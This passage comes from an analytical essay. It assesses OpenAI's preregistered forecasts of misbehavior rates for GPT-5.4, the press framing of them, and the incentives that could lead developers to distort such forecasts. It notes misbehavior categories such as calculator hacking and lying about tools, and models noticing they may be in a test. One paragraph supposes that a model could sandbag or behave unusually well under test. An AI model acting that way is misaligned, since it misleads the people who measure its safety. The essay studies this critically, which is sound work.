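3. **Third hypothesis.** No new kind of misaligned behavior occurs at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 responses or more.

Williams and colleagues report the first two comparisons at three stages. In the table below, the difference is the simulation's average loss (negative log-likelihood) minus the alternative's, per 100,000 responses, so a negative number means the simulation had the lower loss.

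| Stage | Rival | Categories where the simulation did better | Average difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | Previous rate | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| | Hard prompts | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts | Previous rate | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
| | Hard prompts | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | Previous rate | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |
| | Hard prompts | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

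The final *p* of 0.66 for the main hypothesis means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would look at least this good about two-thirds of the time. The result doesn't support the hypothesis, and it doesn't show that the simulation is worse than the baseline.

The comparison changed between April and the final analysis only because the rate of fabricated facts was corrected. The correction moved the average by 11 per 100,000, more than the simulation's lead. The March registration probably contained the same wrong number, since the researchers describe the April update as a change to their own predictions. If so, correcting it would increase the March forecasts' deficit from 4.8 to about 16 per 100,000. The improvements to the simulation therefore seem to have helped a good deal, and the forecasts closest to a real prerelease test did much worse than the final figures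 suggest.

The simulation's miss on calculator hacking accounts for most of its final deficit. Summed over the 20 categories, the simulation's loss exceeded the baseline's by 65 per 100,000, and calculator hacking contributed 57 of that. Without that category, the simulation would still have trailed the baseline, but only by 8 per 100,000.

The comparison with hard prompts looks better for the simulation, with a final *p* of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected the calculation after seeing the outcomes. The result is also fragile, because three of the nine categories (sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism) produced nearly all of the simulation's advantage. Without non-violent wrongdoing, where the hard-prompt formula had to extrapolate far beyond past scores, the same test gives a *p* of 0.09.

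Forecasts from hard prompts were also a weak baseline. Over the same nine categories, the simulation's total error was 55 per 100,000 lower than theirs, and assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a total error 52 per 100,000 lower.

The third hypothesis held, but, as explained earlier, there is little evidence that the search for new misbehavior was as sensitive as the researchers assumed. Under the registered procedure, a separate review would decide whether each candidate behavior was new, and the researchers would then build a grader for it and count how often it occurred.

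### Predicting which rates would rise

The study's best-known figures are 92% and 54%. They are the 12 and 7 of 13 large changes (by a factor of at least 1.5) whose direction the simulation and the hard-prompt tests predicted correctly, and they combine three releases. The category results that Williams and colleagues publish allow a breakdown by release:

| New model | Large changes | Simulation right | Hard prompts right | Simulation right, all nine categories | Hard prompts right, all nine categories |
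|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 | 20 | 16 |

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Forecasts from the simulation were right in all four cases, compared with two for the hard prompts. If small changes are counted as well, each method was right in seven of the nine GPT-5.4 cases.

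The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those were extremism, where the hard-prompt score never changed and so gave no prediction. The researchers reasonably counted this as wrong, but some of the changes in extremism rest on very few instances. The fall from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 represents about four instances in one sample of 200,000 and about two in the next, which could easily be chance. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven.

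The simulation can predict the direction of a change correctly even when its rates are wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction for GPT-5.4 by comparing its simulated rate with the simulated rate for GPT-5.2. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the predicted direction was right. Any flaw that lowers both simulated rates by the same factor doesn't change the predicted direction.

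Predicting the direction of change is useful to a developer that mainly wants to know whether a new model is worse than the last one. The simulation also got the direction right for 84% of the large changes in a wider set of categories, including the honesty categories that have no hard-prompt test. However, none of the three registered hypotheses concerned direction, and a developer doesn't know at forecast time which changes will be large.

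### Nearly every large error was an underestimate

In the final analysis, the April forecasts were too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories:

- calculator hacking (21×)
- extremism (3.5×)
- emotional reliance, which covers encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the model (3.0×)
- fabricated facts (2.5×)
- claims of real-world experience (2.2×)
- harassment and reinforcing delusions (1.7× each)
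- hate and sexual content involving minors (1.6× each)

No forecast was too high by that much. The largest overestimate was for self-harm, where the forecast was 5.5 and the outcome was 3.7, a factor of just under 1.5.

If large errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all nine would be underestimates about one time in 500. The real odds are less extreme because the errors aren't independent: every forecast used the same software and the same users' conversations. But a shared cause would itself be a bias in the method. The simulation also underestimated the rates in most categories for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The previous-rate baseline had no such clear pattern, as it was off by a factor of about 1.5 or more in 11 categories, too low in seven and too high in four.

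An underestimate is worse for a developer than an overestimate, because it makes a release look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's researchers wanted low numbers, and they report that the simulation has a fixed bias. They don't state its direction in the main text, but readers can work it out from the table.

OpenAI reports a modest median error of 1.5× for its predictions in aggregate. The published rates give about the same error for GPT-5.4 alone, but so does the previous-rate baseline. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes, measured on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs from the three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88, but GPT-5.2's old rates correlate almost as well with GPT-5.4's outcomes, at about 0.87. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets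 this rough order right will have a high correlation.

### The 21× miss

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, which could be because users' requests had changed or because the simulated environment didn't work like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, as described earlier. They found that a perfect environment would have left an error of at most about 2.5× in any category. Changed requests can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment.

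That is plausible for this behavior, since a model can misuse the browser tool only if the simulation offers one that works much like ChatGPT's. The researchers mainly suspect the mismatched software mentioned earlier, which they have since fixed. But lying about tools also depends on tools, and their forecast for it was off by only 4%. Either the flaw mostly affected calculator hacking, or two errors happened to cancel out for lying about tools.

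A discussion under the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests another way the environment may have differed. A reader asked what makes a model mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Someone replied that this happens when tools return errors or something else unexpected occurs, such as a file changing after the model last looked at it. The person replying thought this was why GPT-5.2 mentioned tests less often in simulated conversations (0.007%) than in real ones (0.018%).

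If so, the simulation probably contained fewer tool failures than real use. Tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so leaving them out would make forecasts too low. This might help explain the underestimates for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but it poorly explains those for harassment and hate, which have little to do with tools.

The researchers developed their explanation after seeing the outcomes, so only later forecasts can test it. If the difference in software was the main problem, the large underestimates should mostly disappear now that the researchers have fixed that difference.

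### What OpenAI predicted on release day

The system card contains the only estimates that OpenAI clearly produced before the release. OpenAI gave them as percentages of responses that would comply with its policies. The table converts them into violations per 100,000 responses and sets them beside the later figures:

| Category | GPT-5.2, from the card | GPT-5.4 estimate, from the card | April forecast | Outcome |
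|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 55.9 | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 59.5 | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 16.2 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.6 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
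| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 10.8 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

For harassment, the release-day estimate of 46.6 was closer to the outcome than the revised April forecast of 36.5. But the April forecast was closer in eight of the 11 categories, and the median error fell from 1.9× to 1.6×.

OpenAI's release-day estimates had the right direction for only four of the 11 kinds of misbehavior. They implied that eight would become less common than with GPT-5.2, but eight of the 11 became more common. These counts are the same whether GPT-5.2's rates come from the card or the later paper.

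This is probably because the card compares a simulated rate for the new model with a real rate for the old one. If the simulation tends to give rates that are too low, almost any new model will look like an improvement. Comparing two simulated rates, as the researchers did in the paper, largely avoids this problem.

Some of the difference may come from changes in measurement. The card gives GPT-5.2's rate of sexual content as 59.5 per 100,000, while the paper gives 88.7, so OpenAI may have used different samples or graders for the two documents. If so, the outcomes aren't an entirely fair test of the card's estimates, at least for sexual content.

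Emotional reliance is the most worrying example, because two separate tests before release wrongly suggested that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5.2. In long conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke it, GPT-5.4 broke the policy on emotional reliance in 1.5% of responses, down from 4.7% for GPT-5.2. In the replayed conversations, the rate fell from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000. In real use it was 32.1 per 100,000, about two and a half times the rate of 12.6 that the paper gives for GPT-5.2. OpenAI wrote in the card that it would have investigated further if it had seen a more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories, but both tests had shown an improvement in this one.

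### Paper, blog post and press

OpenAI's blog post of June 16 gives a more favorable account than the paper. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered without mentioning that the researchers replaced them after the release. It compares the simulation with the previous-rate baseline only in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer in 8 of them. OpenAI leaves out the registered test over all 20 categories, which did not support the main hypothesis.

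OpenAI also writes in the post that the method "helped surface novel forms of misalignment before release". The paper makes the weaker claim that an audit *would have* found one, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1's release. The post also includes this weaker claim further down.

In their forum announcement, Williams and colleagues present 92% and 54% as results of "our GPT-5.4 study", although nine of the 13 cases come from earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* more accurately describes the 92% as a result for GPT-5 models. It reports that the simulation beat standard safety tests but omits the previous-rate baseline, which forecasts no change and did about as well as the simulation.

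The researchers are more careful in the paper. In the abstract, they claim only that the simulation outperformed baselines built from deliberately difficult prompts, and in the results they report that the main hypothesis failed. A later version has the same numbers and differs mostly in wording. For instance, its abstract adds that the GPT-5.4 predictions were registered.

Some of the clearest criticism comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues write that errors like the one for calculator hacking "limit the reliance one can place on our pipeline in its current form". In the blog post, OpenAI explains that if a method sometimes makes very large errors, a developer deciding whether to release a model can't tell whether a large predicted increase in misbehavior means the model is worse or the simulation is broken.

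The forum reader who asked about tests wanted to know whether the conversations in which a model mentions being tested overlap with those that matter most for safety. If they do, the low average rate in the simulation would be less reassuring, because the model could be suspicious in the conversations where a developer most needs to see its normal behavior. The reply listed situations that trigger suspicion but didn't address how much they overlap with the dangerous ones.

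### What the registration exposed

Registering the average loss over all 20 categories as the main test meant the researchers had to report a disappointing result. Without the registration, they could truthfully have reported only that the simulation predicted 12 of 13 large changes correctly, had a median error of 1.5×, and was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most. Few readers would have thought to ask for the average loss.

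Without preregistration, the comparison with hard prompts would also have looked stronger. Readers would have seen only a *p* of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and couldn't have known that the researchers had changed the calculation after seeing the outcomes. The registered calculation gave a *p* of 0.006, so the change weakened the result, but readers couldn't have known that either.

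The record also includes the March forecasts. Without them, the April forecasts would seem to show what OpenAI could predict at the time of release, but the researchers made those after spending another six weeks fixing their simulation.

Registration had less effect on publicity. The researchers had committed to a main test, but OpenAI did not have to mention it in its blog post, and the best-known figures come from a comparison that was not among the registered hypotheses.

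## How developers could distort forecasts, and what limits it

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mostly too low, but nothing suggests that anyone made them low on purpose, and little depended on them. If regulators, customers or a company's own managers began to act on forecasts, developers would have reasons to register numbers they don't believe or to make the outcome match the forecast.

### Five distortions

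| Distortion | Who gains | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Padding: forecasting a higher rate than one believes | Staff who want to announce that the model did better than expected | Outcomes keep falling below the forecasts |
| Lowballing: forecasting a lower rate than one believes | Managers who want to release the model | Outcomes exceed forecasts, especially forecasts just under a limit |
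| Choosing easy categories | Forecasters who want a good score | Categories disappear between one registration and the next |
| Altering the outcome after release | Anyone already committed to a number | The filters, grader or sampling rules differ from the registered ones |
| Declining to forecast | A developer that expects a bad number or a bad miss | None, unless outsiders were expecting a forecast |

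Rates that barely change are easy to forecast. If a developer had registered only the nine GPT-5.4 categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and used the old rates as its forecasts, it would have been within that factor on all nine without running the new model. It couldn't have known which nine to pick, but how much each category's rate had changed in the past would have helped it guess.

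Changes after release are harder to judge, because some of them are good. A filter that blocks harassing replies protects users, even if it also changes the forecast's score. But a developer could also weaken detection, which protects nobody, by telling the grader to flag only flagrant cases, hiding the model's reasoning from it, or discarding the most troublesome conversations as bad data.

The scoring rule can even discourage a developer from fixing its model. Williams and colleagues registered the difference between the forecast's loss and that of the previous-rate baseline. For a rare behavior with a forecast of *p*, a previous rate of *b* and an outcome of θ, this difference is approximately:

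(*p* − *b*) − θ × ln(*p*/*b*)

Suppose the old rate was 20 per 100,000 conversations and the developer forecasts 30. If the new rate is 30, the forecast scores 2.2 points per 100,000 conversations above the baseline of predicting the old rate. If the developer fixes the problem and the rate drops to 15, the forecast scores 3.9 points below the baseline. If the rate rises to 40, it scores 6.2 points above. A developer that predicted an increase therefore scores better against the baseline the more its model misbehaves. Scoring only the conversations from before a fix, as suggested earlier, removes the penalty for fixing the problem.

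People cause all of these distortions, but a model might also mislead forecasters by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing badly in tests, or by behaving unusually well because it suspects a test. The staff may then honestly report what they measured, so better incentives for forecasters wouldn't help. An auditor can tell a dishonest forecast from a misleading test by rerunning the registered simulation. If the simulation gives 45 per 100,000 and the developer registered 25 without explanation, somebody changed the number. If the simulation also gives 25 but the real rate turns out to be 45, the error came from the simulation, the users' requests or the model's behavior under test.

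### What padding costs and what it buys

Suppose a developer believes that 20 of every 100,000 responses will contain harassment, but it registers 30. Under negative log-likelihood (NLL), the scoring rule for GPT-5.4, the expected extra loss per 100,000 responses is:

30 − 20 − 20 × ln(30/20) = 1.9

That is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per response. Suppose a developer was certain to do "better than forecast" if it padded its forecast, and certain not to otherwise. It would benefit from padding whenever it valued that success at more than 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ on the same scale.

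In practice, padding only raises the chance that the outcome falls below the forecast. Suppose the developer's uncertainty about the rate follows a lognormal distribution with a mean of 20 and a typical error of about a factor of 1.6. The outcome then has a 60% chance of falling below an honest forecast of 20 and an 86% chance of falling below a padded forecast of 30. Because padding adds only about 26 percentage points, the reward has to be worth about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ for padding to be worthwhile.

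Even that is a weak deterrent. The log-likelihood penalty for the simulation's miss on calculator hacking was about 39 times as large as the penalty for this padding would be. Developers also aren't paid for better log-likelihoods, whereas a headline that a model is "safer than predicted" could win customers.

A small amount of padding barely raises the expected loss, because the loss is nearly flat around the honest forecast. Registering 21 instead of an honest 20 raises it by about 0.024 per 100,000, one-eightieth of the increase from registering 30. Any reward for a higher number, however small, therefore gives the developer a reason to pad a little.

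The obvious defense against padding is to stop giving credit for beating the forecast. If a developer forecasts 30 and the outcome is 20, it should report a miss by a factor of 1.5. Comparing the forecast with the previous model's rate also helps. If that rate was about 20, simply reusing it would have been more accurate than the padded forecast.

### Lowballing to get under a limit

Now suppose the company will release the model only if the forecast is below 15 per 100,000. The forecasters still believe the rate will be 20. If they register 20, the company blocks the release, and there is no outcome and no score. If they register 14, the company releases the model, and the expected extra loss is:

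14 − 20 − 20 × ln(14/20) = 1.1 per 100,000

So the penalty for the lie is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per response, less than the penalty for the padding, and the lie lets the developer release the model. The lie would also be hard to prove, because an outcome of 20 would be 1.4 times the forecast, and the median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5×.

People who exaggerate the rate benefit from the same limit. Someone who opposes the release can forecast 100, and if the company blocks the release, nobody will find out that the rate would have been 20. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes this weakness in markets that pay experts for predicting the results of a decision. These markets void predictions about options that nobody carries out, so an expert who manipulates those predictions loses no money.

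Heavier penalties for misses would discourage forecasters from understating the rate of misbehavior. But they would also give nervous forecasters a reason to overstate it, because a high forecast can block the release, and a model that isn't released can't produce a miss.

### When the forecast affects the decision

The theory of proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't influence the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever asked for the forecast.

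In 2010 Othman and Sandholm showed a problem with letting a decision maker use forecasts to choose between options. Chen, Kash and colleagues illustrate it in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* with a manager hiring one of two software developers. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the chances are actually 70% and 80%, and is paid for improving the forecast for whichever developer is hired.

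If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast needed no improvement, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert falsely claims that B is incompetent, the manager hires A, and the expert gets paid for correcting A's forecast. The expert has no interest in who gets the job, so the incentive to lie comes entirely from the scoring.

An AI company could give its forecasters an incentive to distort their forecasts if it had them predict misbehavior for two versions of a model, released the version with the lower forecast, and scored them only on that version. The forecasters would score better by steering the company toward the version they could predict best, even if it misbehaved more.

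Asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision doesn't solve this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that such forecasts remove one kind of influence but introduce another, because the forecaster can misreport some of them to change which option the principal takes. Othman and Sandholm proved that under ordinary scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike, a principal can't always identify and take the best option.

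Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, found a remedy with an awkward requirement. The principal has to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance, and then divide the forecaster's score by the chance of the option taken:

Score = *S*(forecast, outcome) / Pr(option taken)

Suppose that when a model exceeds the company's limit, the company still releases it with 5% probability, and multiplies the forecasters' score by 20 if it does. If their score before multiplying would be *S*, their expected score is 0.05 × 20 × *S* = *S*, the same as if the company always released the model. Forecasters can't raise their expected score by changing the decision, so they have no reason to try. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for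 every question if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

The scheme requires the company to sometimes randomly release a model that it thinks it shouldn't, which would be indefensible when the risks are severe. Making such releases rarer also increases the multiplier on their scores. At a chance of one in 1,000, a single score is multiplied by 1,000, and whoever pays the forecasters could face an enormous bill.

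For ordinary misbehavior, a gentler way to get an outcome may be to give every candidate model, including those over the limit, to a small group of volunteers. If they generate 100,000 responses and the rate is 20 per 100,000, the company should find about 20 cases, give or take four or five. Forecasters who predict the rate in this group can be scored whether or not the company fully releases the model. The volunteers won't behave exactly like other users, so this tests the forecasters' honesty better than it measures the rate in real use.

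Chen and colleagues also propose asking an expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast, and paying the expert according to how well the chosen action turns out. This needs no randomness, but it gives outsiders no number to check.

Both schemes assume that the experts don't care which option wins, which is rarely true of a company that wants to sell its model. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who do care. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, the principal compensates the expert for whatever they lose when the decision goes against them. Nobody is going to pay a developer the full value of a cancelled release. But a developer can apply the idea to its own staff by giving forecasters the same pay, bonus and promotion prospects whether or not the model comes out. (If they own a lot of company stock, this will only partly work.)

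### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also change the rate of misbehavior, for example by alarming staff into adding a filter. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. In one example, a newspaper predicts the probability of a bank run, and its readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, because each would cause a run with that probability.

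A prediction is a *fixed point* if it matches what the forecaster believes once the prediction is public. Proper scoring rules generally don't reward fixed points.

Even a proper scoring rule can reward a developer for overstating risk if the forecast affects how staff act. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of exceeding a harassment limit if the developer forecasts no risk, and that chance falls by 4 percentage points for every 10 points of forecast risk because staff respond to worrying forecasts. The honest forecast is the one that matches the resulting chance, *p* = 0.4 − 0.4*p*, which gives 29%. If the score is the squared error, which is a proper rule, the expected penalty is 0.204 at a forecast of 29% but 0.200 at 33%, although the real chance is then only 27%. The higher forecast scores better because the staff's response makes a breach less likely and the outcome easier to predict,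 which outweighs the loss in accuracy.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured the size of such errors in 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. These were toy cases, so the result is weak evidence of how large the error would be at an AI company.

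For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the forecast's error as small as one likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known cap. But such a rule has to reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and no proper scoring rule can achieve this result with three or more outcomes. A count of misbehaving responses has thousands of possible values, so changing the scoring rule won't solve the problem for misbehavior forecasts in general.

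Other approaches ignore the forecaster's influence when choosing the forecast. One is to revise the forecast repeatedly, each time predicting what would happen given the last one, until the number stops changing. In the harassment example, a forecast of 40% implies a real chance of 24%, a forecast of 24% implies about 30%, and the revisions settle at 29%. For yes-or-no forecasts, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

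It is easier to reduce the influence than to correct for it, for instance by forecasting what the model writes before any filter acts.

### How banks forecast their losses

Banks have worked under similar incentives since the late 1990s, when regulators began letting large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their trading. Each day, a bank forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, known as its *value-at-risk*. A higher forecast obliges the bank to hold more capital, which is expensive, so the bank has a reason to forecast low. But if losses exceed the forecast too often, the regulator raises the capital requirement, which gives the bank a reason to forecast high.

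Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined the loss forecasts of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Over about 3,640 bank-days, losses should have exceeded the forecasts about 36 times, but did so only 16 times. At four of the banks, the average forecast was 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on one day in 100.

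Even with the padding, losses exceeded the banks' forecasts 16 times, and 14 of those were between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. Some of the losses were far larger than forecast. A standard statistical model that used only each bank's past profits and losses adjusted better to the turmoil. Its forecasts were lower on average than the banks', and losses exceeded them on about 1% of days, as intended.

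Canadian banks padded their forecasts even more. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found that losses at the six largest commercial banks exceeded the forecast on two of 7,354 trading days, when 74 were expected. It estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

We can tell from these numbers that the forecasts were too high, but not that the banks inflated them on purpose. Berkowitz and O'Brien note that the banks left fee income out of their forecasts but included it in the profits they compared them with. Some banks also added up the risks of separate portfolios as if all of them would lose money at once, as regulations required. Pérignon and colleagues attribute part of the overstatement to banks underestimating how much their risks offset one another.

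Incentives may still have contributed to the high forecasts. The only formal regulatory test counted losses above the forecast and did not penalize forecasts that were too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien say this may encourage caution, and Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, lists the supervisor's asymmetric penalties as a cause. The three banks with the most padding had less experience with their models, and padding is a sensible response when a bank doesn't trust its model and is penalized only for forecasts that are too low.

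The evidence for deliberate lowballing is stronger. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly observations from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's forecasts are accurate, its losses should exceed them about 0.63 times per quarter. The average was 0.54, which looks excellent, but the rate was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

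They also found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity capital led to 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, more than twice the average number. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks at once. But a bank's model might have deteriorated just as its capital fell, so Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of a penalty threshold. Banks that had just crossed it, and so had less to lose from further misses, had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as those just below it. That is hard to explain by bad models alone, although a bank that has just crossed the threshold may also be in the middle of a bad spell.

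Begley and colleagues conclude that banks' forecasts become "least informative precisely when they matter the most". This suggests that correcting an AI developer's forecasts based on its errors in a calm period could fail badly. The developer might forecast too much misbehavior while nothing depends on the number, then too little when a rival is about to release a better model.

Altering the outcome also has a parallel in banking. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks tested their forecasts against profits that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading within the day, none of which belongs in the measure they were forecasting. The extra income could hide trading losses and make a bad model pass. A developer would make the same mistake if it forecast what the model would write but counted only the responses left after filtering.

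### Company profits and Soviet factories

Executives of public companies often tell investors what profit to expect. They can forecast low to make the target easier to beat, and if they are about to fall short, they can act to raise profits. In a 2005 survey of about 400 financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, around 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. A developer under pressure to meet its forecast for harassment might similarly move staff to that problem from a kind of misbehavior that nobody is counting.

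Soviet factory managers had incentives similar to those of developers forecasting misbehavior, although planners wanted high output and a regulator wants low misbehavior. A manager who admitted how much the factory could produce would get a harder target, so managers understated it. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976), the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed a bonus scheme meant to prevent this. Managers earned more for setting themselves an ambitious target and a little more for exceeding it, but lost a larger amount for falling short.

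The scheme can be turned around for misbehavior, where lower is better. Suppose the developer loses 2 points for each case per 100,000 that it forecasts. It gets back 1 point for each case by which the outcome is below the forecast, and loses 3 for each case by which it is above. If the developer is sure that the rate will be 20, its choices are:

| Forecast | Charge for the forecast | Adjustment for the outcome | Total |
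|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (lowballed) | −28 | −18 | −46 |
| 20 (honest) | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| 30 (padded) | −60 | +10 | −50 |

When the developer is unsure, it does best to forecast the number it thinks the outcome has a (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 50%, chance of exceeding, which is the median of its beliefs. If the penalty for exceeding the forecast were 6 points instead of 3, that chance would be (2 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 20%. Whoever sets the points can therefore choose how cautious the forecast should be, and readers will know what the number means. The developer also still gains from every case it prevents after registration, unlike under the baseline comparison described earlier.

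Weitzman's scheme has two weaknesses here. First, it can't score a release that the company cancels. Second, if planners respond to a good year by demanding more the next year, managers will hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Developers would have a similar reason to hold back if a regulator tightened its limit after every good release.

### Rivals, fixed lists and track records

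Penalties in both directions make the developer care about accuracy. Outsiders also need a way to tell when a particular number looks wrong, and the easiest is probably to compare it with a second forecast of the same rate. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared risk estimates from banks that had jointly made the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A single bank's estimate might have looked reasonable, but the bias was visible next to its partners' estimates.

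Outsiders can make rough forecasts from public chat datasets such as WildChat. These might reveal that a developer's forecast was ten times too low, but not that it was 30% too low. Readers can also compare the developer's forecast with the published rate for its previous model. If the forecast is much lower, they can ask what the developer changed.

A second team inside the company could use the private conversations to make a much better rival forecast. For this to work, both teams have to register their forecasts before seeing each other's, and the company has to publish both. The second team shouldn't report to whoever is responsible for launching the model. It would still share an employer and probably some software with the first team, so close agreement between their forecasts would be only weak evidence that both were honest.

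A fixed list of categories for all developers would prevent them from choosing the easy ones, and a refusal to forecast would show up as a blank. But such lists go out of date quickly. Nobody would have listed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1. Developers would also have a reason to work on the listed categories and neglect the rest. A reasonable compromise is a short compulsory list, plus a rule that once a developer registers a category, it must keep it for, say, the next three releases, unless it publishes a reason for dropping it and continues to report the rate.

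Outsiders can detect steady distortion by checking a long track record of forecasts. Suppose a developer pads every forecast by 50% and its errors otherwise vary about as much as those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the nine categories tabulated earlier. An outsider would need about nine independent errors to distinguish the padding from chance. If the 20 categories of one release provide about as much information as three independent errors, the outsider would need three releases. The errors would then show that the forecasts were biased, but not that the bias was intentional.

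A track record is much less useful for catching a developer that is honest about 19 categories and lies about the one that might block a release. To catch this, outsiders should look at forecasts near the limit. If the limit is 15 and a developer often registers 14 but hardly ever 16, it is probably adjusting its numbers. With only a few releases a year, this pattern would take a long time to emerge, so an auditor who can rerun the simulation is a better safeguard.

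### Forecasts as evidence in court

A company's lawyers may object to publishing any forecast. Suppose a developer forecasts that 4 of every 100,000 responses will give unsafe help with self-harm, releases the model, and a user dies after receiving such a response. The family's lawyers could use the forecast to argue that the company knew this would happen and released the model anyway. In US negligence cases, courts consider whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and evidence that a company knowingly disregarded a serious risk can increase the damages.

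This fear could lead a developer to forecast low or not at all. But a low forecast also carries legal risk, because customers or investors might claim that it misled them. Keeping the forecast private doesn't reliably protect the developer, since a court can order it to hand over internal documents. A developer that publishes violation rates in its system cards has already admitted that some violations will occur, so a forecast of a few more cases per 100,000 may add little to what a plaintiff could already prove. The forecast would add more if it predicted a sharp increase and the developer did nothing about it.

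Existing US legal protections cover only parts of the problem. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects public companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts if the forecast came with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investors can't show that the company knew it was false. This might help a developer whose share price fell after its forecast proved too low, but it doesn't cover lawsuits by injured users. A federal rule of evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence. That could cover a filter added after someone was hurt, but not a forecast made beforehand.

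Legislators could write a narrower protection for forecasts. For example, they could bar plaintiffs from using a forecast as proof of negligence if the developer registered it on time, kept the grader fixed and published the result. The protection should exclude forecasts that the developer didn't believe, and it shouldn't cover the decision to release the model. Otherwise a developer could protect itself from the consequences of a known danger by predicting it. That exception matters most for severe harm, where a court has good reason to ask what the company expected. For harassment or invented facts, the public probably gains more from an honest forecast than plaintiffs lose by being unable to use it.

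## Using forecasts and misses in release decisions

A forecast can stop a bad release only if the developer has decided beforehand what predicted rate of misbehavior would delay the release. OpenAI has published forecasts with several releases since March 2026 without naming a rate at which it would have held the model back. It has mostly used the forecasts to look for signs that a new model is worse than the last one.

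### How OpenAI has used its forecasts

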